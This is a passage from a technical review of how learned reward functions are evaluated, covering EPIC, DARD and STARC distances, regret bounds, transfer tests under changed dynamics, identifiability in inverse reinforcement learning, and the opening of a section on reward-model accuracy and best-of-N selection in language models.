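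In continuous environments, a policy can spend all its time on transitions whose total weight is zero, so the learned reward could be arbitrarily wrong there without changing the distance. Gleave and colleagues rule this out by assuming a limit on how sharply rewards can change between nearby transitions. The bound then has an extra term, which grows with this limit and with how far the policies' transitions lie from the covered ones.

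### Distances and returns in a maze

The experiment used PointMaze, a simulated task in which a point must go around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned rewards in four ways: regression onto the hidden reward's values, preference comparisons, AIRL with a state-only reward, and AIRL with a state-action reward. All the training data came from the hidden reward or from an expert trained on it.

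They computed each reward's distance from the hidden reward under three coverage distributions. The first came from a policy that acts at random, the second from an expert, and the third from a policy that switches between the two with probability 0.05 at each step. Then they trained new policies with PPO on each frozen reward, using nine seeds, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. A policy trained in the original maze runs into the moved wall. The table also includes Mirage, a reward they designed to have a small distance from the hidden reward but yield a poor policy.

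| Reward | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | EPIC, mixture | Generator's return | Retrained, original maze | Retrained, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
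| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | – | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The row for AIRL with states and actions shows the largest contrast. AIRL's generator policy, trained alongside the reward, had a return of −5.05, about the same as policies trained on the hidden reward, but new policies trained on the finished AIRL reward scored −30.7 in the same maze. A benchmark that evaluated only the generator would have given AIRL an excellent score, even though its reward was useless for training another agent.

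EPIC detected this without training a policy. A distance above 0.71 means the canonical rewards are negatively correlated, and the distances for this reward correspond to correlations of −0.20, −0.73 and −0.60. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the AIRL rewards are reasonable on the transitions the generator makes but fail on those a new policy makes while it is still learning. The distance of 0.930 under expert coverage fits this explanation poorly, since a successful generator should move much as the expert does. Perhaps the generator learned from a long sequence of changing rewards, and the last one is not enough to teach the task by itself. The impossible moves that EPIC includes could also have raised the distance.

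Among the four learned rewards, those at small distances from the hidden reward produced policies with good returns in both mazes. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the rewards fall into two groups, a close one that gave good policies and a distant one that gave bad policies. Within the close group, distance ranked the rewards incorrectly in the second maze. The reward learned by regression was closer to the hidden reward than the one learned from preferences under all three distributions, but policies trained on it had lower returns, and the 95% intervals (−6.83 to −5.63 for regression and −5.22 to −4.88 for preferences) do not overlap. At such small distances, how easily PPO can learn from a reward seems to matter more than the remaining error. Gleave and colleagues also measured snapshots of each reward during its training and found that distance and regret rose and fell together.

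Wulfe and colleagues repeated part of the experiment but could not reproduce the returns exactly. In the original maze, they measured returns of −4.73 for the hidden reward and −8.02 for regression, with standard errors of 0.48 and 0.95. The EPIC distance under random coverage was 0.015, less than half the value in the first study, but the loss in return was more than ten times as large.

### A reward designed to look close

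Mirage equals the hidden reward except near one state, where it gives more reward than at the true goal. That state is far from the agent's start, on the other side of the wall, so a random policy rarely reaches it and an expert heading for the goal almost never does. Under random coverage, Mirage's distance from the hidden reward was 0.017, lower than that of any learned reward. Under expert coverage, it was almost indistinguishable from the hidden reward. Policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4.

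This is consistent with the regret bound because K is very large. A policy that is optimal for Mirage spends most of its time near the mirage, where the random and expert coverage distributions put almost no weight. If random behaviour produced the relevant transitions once in 100,000, K would have to be about 100,000.

The distance under the mixture was 0.397, which revealed the fault. The agent went round the wall in the expert phases and left the path to the goal in the random phases. A suitable coverage distribution therefore existed, but a researcher might not find one for an unknown flaw. Gleave and colleagues knew where the mirage was, and they could train an expert policy only because they had the hidden reward.

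They conclude that any black-box test, which queries a reward function without examining how it works, is predictive only for the transitions visited during testing. More samples help only if they include transitions where the reward function is wrong. EPIC used 32,768 sampled transitions to compute each distance. If the faulty region comes up once in 100,000 transitions, a sample of that size has a 72% chance of missing it entirely. Even a few transitions from that region will hardly change the correlation unless the error is very large.

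The rollout method is also a black-box test, but it detected the error in Mirage because training pushes the policy towards high learned reward, which is where Mirage is wrong. Neither test can rule out errors in places it does not visit, unless the researcher assumes that the reward is smooth or examines the function itself.

Gleave and colleagues also tried four deliberately bad coverage distributions. In one, called Jail, the agent acts at random inside a tiny square that excludes the goal. The regression reward, which trains near-expert policies, had a distance of 0.705 under Jail, about the same as an unrelated reward. Mirage had a distance of 0.00003. Narrow coverage can therefore make a good reward look bad, as well as make a bad one look good. They report that the ranking of the learned rewards changed in only one of the four cases, but their printed distances show that it changed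 in two. The two AIRL rewards also swapped places when the coverage came from a policy that heads for the corner opposite the goal.

Still, of the distances they compared, EPIC was the most consistent across coverage distributions. Its value for the reward learned by state-only AIRL was five to eight times its value for the reward learned from preferences under all three ordinary distributions. For the method that searches for the nearest equivalent reward, that ratio fell from 96 under random coverage to 2 under expert coverage. For episode-return correlation, it fell from 22 to about 1.5.

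### Where EPIC misleads

EPIC's worst errors in the experiments of Wulfe and colleagues came from the impossible moves that it includes. On Bouncing Balls, the regression reward, which EPIC had placed almost as far away as an unrelated one, trained policies with a true return of 12.0, compared with 9.6 for policies trained on the hidden reward. On Reacher, the simulated arm, they found these distances under random coverage, and returns averaged over five seeds:

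| Reward | EPIC | DARD | True return (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 82.4 (1.1) |
| Hidden reward, shaped | 0.000 | 0.000 | 78.4 (3.2) |
| Shaped, with noise on impossible moves | 0.529 | 0.000 | 83.4 (0.7) |
| Regression | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 (1.3) |
| Preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 (5.0) |

EPIC puts the preference reward slightly closer to the true reward than the regression reward is, although policies trained on the preference reward had a much lower return (33, against 82 for the regression reward). Wulfe and colleagues treat this reversal as a central failure of EPIC. The reversal could be chance, since the gap between the two distances is only about 1.5 times its standard error. But even then, EPIC has failed at its main purpose, because it cannot separate two rewards that train such different policies.

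DARD ranks the two rewards correctly, by a margin of almost five standard errors. But the margin is small compared with the difference in return. The reward with a distance of 0.050 led to no loss of return, and the one with a distance of 0.064 led to a loss of 60%. A researcher who saw only the DARD column would have had no reason to expect such a large loss. The experiment doesn't show whether the preference reward has a small error in an important place or is just hard for PPO to optimise.

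DARD failed in PointMaze, where the time steps are very short. The regression reward's DARD distance was 0.195 under random coverage and 0.480 under expert coverage, compared with 0.015 and 0.034 for EPIC. When Wulfe and colleagues made each time step five times longer, the DARD distances fell to 0.016 and 0.048.

Using a model of the dynamics also creates a new coverage problem. Wulfe and colleagues describe a transition model for driving that never predicts collisions because they are rare in its training data. Two rewards that differ only in how they treat collisions could then look identical, unless the evaluation data contain some crashes. DARD has no regret bound, and Skalse and colleagues worry that some pairs of rewards may have a small DARD distance but unlimited regret.

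### Upper and lower bounds for STARC

The EPIC bound covers only policies that are optimal for one of the two rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove a more general bound for STARC distances, which covers any pair of policies π₁ and π₂ for which the learned reward rates π₂ at least as highly as π₁. Moving from π₁ to π₂ then looks harmless or better to an optimiser. For any STARC distance d, the true return lost by this move satisfies

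G(π₁) − G(π₂) ≤ U × (max G − min G) × d

where max G and min G are the highest and lowest true returns of any policy. There is also always some pair of this kind for which

G(π₁) − G(π₂) ≥ L × (max G − min G) × d

U and L are positive constants that depend on the environment and the chosen STARC distance but not on the rewards. The first inequality means that a small distance guarantees a small worst-case loss, and the second means that a small worst-case loss requires a small distance. Skalse and colleagues prove that any two distances with both properties differ by at most constant factors, so no other measure can do much better in this sense.

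In the three-state example, suppose the agent starts in C. One policy moves to A or B with equal probability and stays there, for a true return of 75. Another stays in C, for a true return of 0. Both have a learned return of 50, so an optimiser that follows the learned reward could choose the second and lose 75% of the available range, even though the true and learned rewards share an optimal policy. The STARC distance between the rewards is 1. When A becomes unreachable, the distance rises to 2 and the worst-case loss is the whole range.

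Gleave and colleagues write that no distance between reward functions can give a lower bound on regret that holds in every environment. They give the example of an environment that moves the agent to a random state whatever action it takes. If the rewards depend only on states, every policy has the same return, so regret is zero however different the reward functions are.

The two results are compatible because a STARC distance is defined for one environment. In the random environment, all such rewards canonicalise to zero, so the STARC distance between them is zero, as is the range of returns. Gleave and colleagues' remark applies to a single distance, such as EPIC, that is meant to hold under all dynamics. The results also concern different kinds of regret. While A is reachable, the regret between optimal policies is zero and the STARC distance is 1, so no lower bound on that kind of regret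 could hold. The STARC bound holds because it covers the pair of policies that differ by 75.

Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC has neither property. Its bound scales with the size of the reward function, which can be huge even when the returns of different policies hardly differ. For example, suppose an agent chooses left or right, its choice does not affect which state comes next, and half of all transitions between states are impossible. The true reward is 1 for left and −1 for right on possible transitions, and 1,000 for left and −1,000 for right on impossible ones. The learned reward is the same on impossible transitions but has the opposite sign on possible ones. Under uniform coverage, the EPIC distance is only 0.001, but the best policy for the learned reward always chooses right and gets the worst possible return under the true reward.

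The EPIC bound still holds here. The root mean square of the true reward is 707, so even with K = 1 the bound allows a loss of about 11 per step, and the actual loss is 2. But you can't tell from the bound that 2 is the most the agent could have lost. The distance would have been 1 with coverage from real rollouts, which would have exposed the fault.

To compare the measures, Skalse and colleagues generated small random environments with 32 states and four actions, along with 49,152 pairs of random rewards. They calculated the regret between optimal policies and correlated it with 223 measures. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance with the same scaling. Measuring size in a different way raised the STARC correlation to 0.873. STARC did better than EPIC and DARD, but even a correlation of 0.873 leaves about a quarter of the variation in regret unexplained.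 Random rewards also differ from learned ones, whose errors tend to be concentrated where the training data are sparse.

### Low average error and high regret

Most developers of learned rewards check the average error on held-out data rather than computing EPIC or STARC, but this measure has the same problem. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al.) shows that a learned reward can have low average error on the data distribution and still lead to high regret after optimisation.

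The dead-end example had the same fault. A single decision can show how this fault depends on the data. An agent chooses among three options, and the data come from people who nearly always choose sensibly.

| Option | Share of the data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| Mediocre | 9.9% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bad | 0.1% | 0 | 1.1 |

The average error is 0.001 × 1.1 = 0.0011. A test set of 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of not including the bad option, in which case the measured error is zero. But an agent that maximises the learned reward chooses the bad option every time and gains none of the reward it could have.

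A step in the proof of the EPIC bound covers this case. Gleave and colleagues show that

regret ≤ 2K / (1 − γ) × average absolute error

where K has the same meaning as before, with the data as the coverage distribution. The trained agent chooses with certainty an option that makes up 0.1% of the data, so K is 1,000. With a single decision, γ is effectively 0, and the bound is 2 × 1,000 × 0.0011 = 2.2. The actual regret is 1.

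The formula also suggests that one way to prevent the failure is to lower the error. For the bad option to look at least as good as the good one, the learned reward's errors on the two must total at least 1, which makes the average error at least 0.001. Below that level, the agent cannot choose the bad option. But the safe level depends on the data, so no single threshold is safe for every data set. If the bad option made up 0.01% of the data, the same mistake would produce an average error of only 0.00011.

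Another remedy is better coverage. If each option made up a third of the data, K would be 3 and the same mistake would raise the average error to 0.37, which would be easy to notice. Good coverage is harder to get in long tasks. If a state can be reached only by making ten correct choices in a row, with four options each time, random attempts will reach it about once in a million tries, but an optimiser can learn to reach it every time.

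The researcher can also limit how far the policy moves from the data. If the agent may choose no option more than ten times as often as it appears in the data, it chooses the bad option 1% of the time and the good one 99%, and its regret is 0.01. This limit protects against errors in the reward, but it also restricts improvement when the best option is rare in the data.

### Using distances and trained policies together

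A small distance is evidence that a good optimiser would lose little true return, provided the coverage distribution includes the states its policy would visit. It doesn't show that a particular optimiser will succeed. On Bouncing Balls, the hidden reward and its shaped version have zero distance under both EPIC and DARD, but policies trained on them had returns of 9.6 and 12.0 (standard errors 0.4 and 0.2). Both rewards have the same optimal policies, so the whole gap comes from training.

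Wulfe and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale when they trained a policy on each of 128 random rewards for Reacher. Each reward was a weighted sum of the distance to the goal, the size of the agent's actions and a term for reaching the goal. Small DARD distances generally went with high returns, but there were exceptions. Some rewards close to the true one gave poor policies because they depended almost entirely on reaching the goal, which made them sparse. Earlier trials suggested that longer training would have fixed this. Some distant rewards gave good policies because they hardly penalised large actions. The agent moved quickly to the goal, incurred the true reward's penalty for large actions for a few steps and then stayed almost still.

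Distances are most useful for screening, because they are quick to compute. On the point-on-a-line task, Gleave and colleagues used a reduced version of EPIC to compare five rewards in 17 seconds. They estimate that training policies on those rewards would take more than four hours, even with only three seeds. A large distance is a reason to look for the cause before training, but not to discard the reward. In the three-state example, regret was zero even though the distance was 0.5.

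If a learned reward passes the distance test, a researcher can train a policy on it, add the policy's transitions to the coverage distribution, and compute the distance again. These transitions supply half of the coverage that the regret bound requires, and on a benchmark, an expert trained on the hidden reward can supply the other half. When the policy does badly, the learned reward is at fault if the distance rises sharply, as it would for Mirage, but the optimiser is the more likely cause if the distance stays near zero.

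## Testing what was learned under new dynamics

A reward distance depends on which transitions the researcher samples, and a return depends on the environment where the policy runs. A researcher can test whether a learned reward is useful elsewhere by changing the environment and training a new policy on the same reward.

The argument for this test is that a reward function describes a goal, while a policy describes a way to reach it under particular dynamics. If someone moves a wall so that it blocks the old route, the goal stays the same. An agent with the right reward can find a new route, but an agent that copied the expert's movements runs into the wall. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) compares this with the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 critique of forecasting models. People adapt their decisions to the rules in force, so a model fitted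 to past decisions fails when the rules change, and predicting what people will do under the new rules requires knowing what they want.

### The transfer protocol

The test has six steps:

1. Learn a reward from demonstrations or comparisons in one environment.
2. Freeze the reward and set aside any policy trained alongside it.
3. Change the dynamics or the layout, but keep the hidden reward the same.
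4. Train a new policy from scratch on the frozen reward in the changed environment.
5. Score this policy by its return under the hidden reward.
6. Compare it with a policy moved unchanged from the old environment, and with a policy trained on the hidden reward in the new one.

Fu and colleagues ran this test on two tasks. In the first, a point has to get round a wall to a goal. The opening was on the left during training and on the right in the test. In the second, a four-legged ant learned to run forwards, and the researchers then shrank and disabled two of its front legs. They compared AIRL with GAIL and with GAN-GCL, an adversarial method that classifies whole trajectories instead of single steps. These are the mean returns over five runs:

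| Trained on, or transferred | Maze, opening moved | Ant, two legs disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL reward, state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL reward, state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAN-GCL reward, state only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL reward, state and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL policy, unchanged | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, a policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward did almost as well as one trained on the hidden reward. On the damaged ant, training on AIRL's reward earned 41% of the return from training on the hidden reward, but the ant did move forwards. It turned to face the direction of travel and crawled on its hind legs, whereas the intact ant had run sideways. None of the other methods moved the damaged ant forwards.

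On all four standard tasks where the environment did not change, the state-action version of AIRL had a higher return than the state-only version, for example 1,840 against 892 on Half Cheetah. A researcher who looked only at those scores would have chosen the state-action version, whose reward fails when the wall moves.

GAN-GCL's low scores on the damaged ant may have nothing to do with transfer, because it had also done badly on the intact ant, with a return of 461 against the expert's 1,538. Fu and colleagues' result shows that a state-only reward can transfer, but AIRL may not reliably produce one that does. When Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained new policies on a state-only AIRL reward in a similar maze, the policies did badly even with the wall in its original place.

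### How a reward can absorb the old dynamics

Fu and colleagues use a three-state example to explain why the state-action reward fails. An agent starts at home, where action 1 leads to state A and action 2 leads to state B. From either state it can only return home. The hidden reward is 1 for returning from A and −1 for returning from B. Shaping with a potential of 1 at A, −1 at B and 0 at home moves these rewards one step earlier:

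| Move | Hidden reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 at home | 0 | 1 |
| Action 2 at home | 0 | −1 |
| Return from A | 1 | 0 |
| Return from B | −1 | 0 |

With either column, the agent chooses action 1 every time. Now suppose someone swaps the effects of the two actions, so that action 1 leads to B. The learned reward is still higher for action 1, so the agent goes to B on every trip. Over 100 steps without discounting, its true return is −50, although a return of 50 was possible.

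Potential shaping preserves the optimal policies under any dynamics when the reward depends on the state the agent actually reaches. But a reward that depends only on the state and action has to use the potential of the state that the action led to during training. If the action leads to a different state under the new dynamics, the potentials no longer cancel.

In the extreme case, the reward encodes only the old policy. Fu and colleagues show that, at the optimum, the reward learned by an unrestricted state-action version of AIRL is log π(a | s), so training on it amounts to copying the expert's action probabilities. This would explain why the state-action reward did about as badly in the altered maze as the unchanged GAIL policy.

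If the hidden reward depends only on the state, making the learned reward depend only on the state removes the problem. Under the conditions described earlier, AIRL then recovers the hidden reward up to a constant, and that reward works under all dynamics. Fu and colleagues tested this on random tasks with 16 states and four actions. The state-only version recovered the hidden reward, while the state-action version learned a shaped reward.

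Their converse claim, that only a state-only reward can be safe under all dynamics, is too strong. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a state-only reward makes it depend on the next state, but by the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell, this leaves the optimal policies unchanged under any dynamics. The three-state example rules out only rewards that can't depend on the next state.

Restricting the learned reward to depend only on the state also has a drawback, because people may care about actions themselves, such as how much effort a robot uses. Freire and colleagues found that state-only versions of AIRL and preference learning did poorly on a diagnostic task where the hidden reward depends on the chosen action. A researcher who imposes the restriction is supplying information about the hidden reward, and that information may be wrong.

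### What one environment leaves undetermined

Better algorithms can't remove all of this ambiguity, because different rewards can explain the same demonstrations perfectly. Cao and colleagues worked out exactly which rewards do so for an expert who receives a bonus of β times the entropy of its action choices. Such an expert takes better actions more often but sometimes takes worse ones, so its action probabilities reveal how strongly it prefers one action to another. Even so, for any function v that assigns a number to each state, the reward

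R(s, a) = β log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[ v(s′) ]

makes the expert's policy π optimal. The average over next states uses the training environment's dynamics, which is how they enter the reward. Setting v to zero everywhere gives the familiar reward β log π.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. In a task with 16 states and four actions, a state-action reward has 64 values. The action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy has only three independent numbers per state, or 48 in all. That leaves 16 reward values free, one per state, however many demonstrations there are. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend this result to continuous states and actions, and note that the demonstrations also leave the reward undetermined wherever the expert never goes.

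A small constructed example shows why this matters for transfer. An agent can take a prize now or wait one step and take another, and taking either prize ends the episode. Let x be the reward for the first prize, y the reward for the later one, and zero the reward for waiting. With β = 1, the log-odds of taking the first prize are x − γy. If an agent with γ = 0.9 takes the first prize 31% of the time, then x − 0.9y = −0.8.

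Rewards of x = 1 and y = 2 fit this behaviour, and so do x = −0.8 and y = 0. With the first pair, the agent likes both prizes and usually waits for the larger one, while with the second it dislikes the early prize and gets nothing from the later one. No number of demonstrations in this environment can distinguish the two pairs. But if the later prize disappears, an agent with the first pair takes the early prize 73% of the time, while one with the second still takes it 31% of the time.

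### What a second environment or discount adds

Observing the same agent under another discount factor determines x and y. With γ = 0.5, an agent with x = 1 and y = 2 takes the early prize half the time, which gives a second equation, x − 0.5y = 0. Only x = 1 and y = 2 satisfy both equations. Changing the dynamics so that waiting leads to the later prize only half the time would also give a second equation.

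Cao and colleagues prove in general that the behavior of two experts with the same reward but different discount factors or dynamics determines the reward up to a constant, provided that the two environments differ enough. The reward is hard to recover from a single environment because an expert's choice combines what it gains now with what it expects later. A second environment changes how the two combine.

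A time limit can have a similar effect within one environment. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Kim and colleagues studied tasks with deterministic dynamics, a fixed number of steps and a reward that doesn't change over time. The expert's choices on the final step depend only on immediate rewards, while its earlier choices also depend on future rewards. Comparing the final choices with the earlier ones can identify the reward up to a constant, and Cao and colleagues extend this result to random dynamics.

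The deadline does not always help. For example, an agent that must move to an adjacent square of a chessboard on every step alternates between black and white whatever it does. A bonus on all black squares therefore adds the same amount to every policy's return and never affects behaviour. If the agent could stay put, the bonus would affect its choices.

These results assume that the researcher knows the expert's policy exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how badly reward learning can fail with a finite number of demonstrations. Its example has two states, 0 and 1, and a hidden reward of 1 for each step spent in state 1. In one training environment, the next state is 0 with probability 75% whatever the agent does. In the other, this probability is 25%, except that one action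 in state 0 raises it very slightly.

These two environments satisfy the exact condition for identifying the reward. But the agent's actions have almost no effect in either, so the expert acts almost at random. As a result, the true reward with its sign reversed explains the demonstrations almost as well as the true reward does. In a third environment, the agent can choose whether to stay in state 1 or leave it for a step. An agent trained on the reversed reward leaves whenever it can. Starting from state 1 with γ = 0.9 and no entropy bonus, it earns a true return of about 5.3, while staying would earn 10.

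Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle. The angle is zero when the two environments leave some of the same ambiguity in place, beyond a constant, and it grows as their ambiguities overlap less. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, the loss in any new environment is at most

ε̂ / (C × sin²(θ/2))

where θ is the angle and C depends on the task. For small angles, halving θ makes the bound four times as large. They also prove that a reward learned in one environment transfers to others that are similar enough.

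The bound is nearly useless as a numerical guarantee. With the usual entropy bonus, five actions and γ = 0.99, one of its factors alone is 5¹⁰², or about 10⁷¹. But the predicted pattern appeared in experiments. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour used a grid in which wind sometimes pushes the agent an extra cell. They learned rewards from one expert in a north wind and another in an east wind, then tested those rewards in a south wind and in still air with the agent's actions relabelled. Stronger wind made the training environments differ more, and the learned rewards transferred better.

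The direction of transfer also affects the result. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two environments where a reward taught in the first works in both, but a reward taught only in the second can fail in the first, because the second environment's layout leaves more rewards consistent with the teaching. With the same algorithm, training in the first environment and testing in the second would therefore give a better result than the reverse.

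### When a copied policy transfers better

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) found that learned rewards did not beat copied policies under new dynamics when all the demonstrations came from one environment, contrary to what the argument for the transfer test suggests. Villin and colleagues generated random tasks with 20 states and five actions, gave each method 100 expert trajectories, and tested it under 1,000 new sets of dynamics. They trained a new policy on each learned reward for every test environment, but used a single policy throughout for cloning and for RIME, which imitates experts from several environments.

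The table gives the largest loss over the 1,000 environments, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs. The ten available training environments were about equally different from each other in one column, while in the other some pairs were much more alike than others.

| What the method learned, and from where | Similar differences | Varied differences |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
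| Cloned policy, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| GAIL, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| RIME policy, several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Reward, all ten in rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward, environments chosen by the algorithm | 2.86 | 12.63 |

Cloning beat the single-environment reward in both columns, and the standard errors are far too small for chance to explain the gaps. The learned reward could depend on both state and action, so it could encode the old dynamics, as in Fu and colleagues' experiments. Training a new policy on such a reward can work less well than repeating the expert's old choices.

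Demonstrations from several environments made a much larger difference. In the first column, even the single RIME policy had about a quarter of the loss of the single-environment reward. The best method chose each new environment to reveal as much as possible about the parts of the reward that were still uncertain. In a separate experiment with 100 mazes, this method needed 20 demonstrations to match what rotation achieved with 100. It often chose mazes in which the agent couldn't reach any goal, where an expert's random wandering reveals that all the reachable squares are equally good.

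These results come from small, exactly solvable tasks and measure the worst case, so a method that usually transfers well but fails badly once scores poorly. They are still evidence against the assumption that a reward inherently transfers better than a policy. How much the demonstrations reveal about the reward can matter more than whether the method learns a reward or a policy.

### Policies that have to generalise by themselves

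Another kind of test changes the environment and runs the learned policy in it without any retraining. This puts imitation learning and reward learning on an equal footing at test time, because neither policy is optimised in the test environment.

MAGICAL is a benchmark of this kind, with eight tasks in which a simulated robot drives around a square workspace and, in most tasks, pushes coloured blocks. Each algorithm learns from ten human demonstrations of a task in one setting. The researcher then runs the policy for 100 episodes in each of several altered settings, which change the layout, the colours, the shapes, the number of blocks, the dynamics, or all of these at once. A program scores the final arrangement from 0 to 1. In one task, the robot must move every block that matches a coloured region into that region. If it moves in three of the four matching blocks and one that doesn't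 match, it scores 3/4 × (1 − 1/4), or about 0.56.

The designers had to leave out some combinations because the demonstrations would not have determined the right behaviour. In one task, the robot pushes a block from the bottom right corner to the top left. If the block started somewhere else, the goal could be either the top left or the opposite side of the workspace, and both fit every demonstration. In other tasks, the demonstrators deliberately varied what didn't matter. When sorting blocks by colour, for example, they put the groups in different places so that an algorithm could learn that the positions were unimportant.

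A policy can fail in these tests for reasons unrelated to the goal. The robot learned faster and generalised better with a camera view centred on itself than with a fixed view of the whole workspace. The goal was the same in both cases, so the difference came from how the policy processed the images.

InitShift, one of Freire and colleagues' diagnostic tasks, isolates the problem of missing information. The agent moves down a small tree with two branches, each ending in two leaves. The leaves on one branch are worth 1 and −1, and those on the other are worth −1 and 2. The expert starts at the root and always goes to the leaf worth 2. The learner starts on the other branch, where it can reach only the leaves worth 1 and −1, and the demonstrations contain nothing about either.

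Only preference learning succeeded, and every algorithm that learned from demonstrations failed. Those whose rewards depended on actions did worse than random, because the expert always took action 1, and from the learner's starting point that action leads to the leaf worth −1. Those with state-only rewards chose roughly at random.

This is evidence about the data, not about which algorithm is better at finding goals. The preference learner compared trajectories from the new starting point, labelled with the hidden reward, so it had exactly the information the other methods lacked. One demonstration from the new start would also have shown which leaf was better.

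### What the transfer score mixes together

Retraining makes the result depend on the policy optimiser again. On the damaged ant, a policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward earned 185 less than one trained on the hidden reward, a gap that combines errors in the reward with failures of the optimiser. The learned reward may also have been unreliable for the new body. *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States* (2025) points out that ants with different disabled legs visit different states, which makes a reward learned on one hard to reuse on another. Its method bases the reward on features that change less, such as the movement of the torso.

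The comparison with imitation is also uneven. Fu and colleagues used the AIRL reward to train a new policy in the altered environment, while they ran the GAIL policy there without any practice. The GAIL policy's failure shows that a fixed policy can't get past a wall, but not what an imitator could do with the same amount of practice.

Some imitation methods are designed to use such practice. *State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch* presents a method that learns from the states the expert visited and ignores its actions, since the same action leads to different states under new dynamics. *State Alignment-based Imitation Learning* tested a similar idea on agents with altered physics or disabled limbs. It reports that its method performed decently where existing ones failed or received very little reward, and that a point agent and an ant agent could learn to navigate a maze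 by imitating each other. These methods would be fairer comparisons for AIRL than an unchanged GAIL policy.

An imitator that tries to visit the expert's positions might do well on the damaged ant, whose torso still has to move forwards. The altered maze looks harder, because the imitator would head for the opening that is now closed. Any advantage of reward learning over imitation with equal practice is therefore more likely to appear when the route to the goal changes than when only the body changes.

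The test result can depend on which change in dynamics is chosen. When Villin and colleagues used training environments that all revealed the same information about the reward, every method performed about equally well. A very small change gives a copied policy a good score, while a very large one can leave even a policy trained on the hidden reward with a poor return. The location of the change also matters. *Dynamics Adapted Imitation Learning* proves an error bound for its method that depends only on how much the dynamics differ where the best policy for the new environment goes, so a change elsewhere may leave the task as easy as before.

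### A fairer comparison

A fairer test would give every method demonstrations from the same training environments, then run five kinds of policy in each altered environment:

| Policy in the altered environment | Why include it |
|---|---|
| Original policy, unchanged | Shows whether the change matters |
| Imitator that practises there, using the old demonstrations | Separates the value of the reward from that of practice |
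| New policy trained on the learned reward | Tests the learned reward |
| New policy trained on a trivial reward | Shows how much return the environment gives away |
| New policy trained on the hidden reward | Shows whether the optimiser can handle the task |

All but the first would get the same number of steps in the altered environment. The researcher would also train new policies in the original environment, because a reward that fails there has a problem other than transfer. GAN-GCL's results on the ant illustrate why this control is needed.

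The researcher would choose the altered environments before seeing any results. They would range from small changes to large ones and include changes to both the agent's body and the routes available to it. The researcher could not use the hidden reward in those environments for tuning. If preference learners can collect comparisons in the altered environment, the other methods should be able to collect demonstrations there. To address optimiser error, the researcher would again use an exact planner on small tasks and several optimisers on larger ones.

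Even this design would test only the changes that the researcher sampled. Villin and colleagues split their bound on the loss in a new environment into two parts. The first shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. The second comes from aspects of the reward that none of the training environments reveals, so more demonstrations in those environments can't reduce it. A badly wrong reward can pass every test if performance in the test environments doesn't depend on those aspects. If it does, a reward can fail even though the algorithm learned everything it could from the demonstrations, as happened on InitShift.

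The test also assumes that the hidden reward still represents what people want after the change. An ant that drags itself forwards on two legs gets credit for its speed, but the owner of a damaged robot might prefer it to stop.

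## Reward-model scores and the policies they train in language models and robotics

The dispute over the hidden-reward test now matters most for language models. Their learned reward is usually a reward model, a neural network that scores an answer to a prompt, and the policy is the language model that writes the answers. Developers can compute a static score for a reward model by testing it on a fixed set of answers whose correct ranking they know. They can also use the reward model to select or train a policy and then score what the policy writes, which is the same as the rollout method.

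### Pairwise accuracy and best-of-N selection

The usual static score is pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the reward model scores the better answer higher; random guessing gives 50%.

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N selection. The language model writes N answers to the same prompt, and the user receives the one the reward model scores highest. This involves no training, but the result still depends on N and on the language model.

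Two reward models with the same accuracy can select very different answers. Suppose a language model writes these four:

| Answer | True quality | Score from model J | Score from model K |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Both reward models rank four of the six pairs correctly, an accuracy of 67%. J wrongly places C above A and B, while K wrongly places D above B and C. When choosing among all four answers, J selects C, worth 3, and K selects A, worth 10.

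When the choice is between two of the four answers, drawn at random, the selected answer is worth 6.2 on average with J and 6.3 with K. Equal accuracy predicts nearly equal results when N is 2 but fails badly as a predictor when N is 4. Mistakes at the top of the ranking matter more as N grows, for the same reason that a reward with low average error can lead to high regret.

### Accuracy ignores the gaps between scores

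Training a policy brings in a second property that accuracy misses, which is how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* measures this by reward variance:

V = E[ (r(y) − E[r(y)])² ], averaged over the answers y that the policy writes

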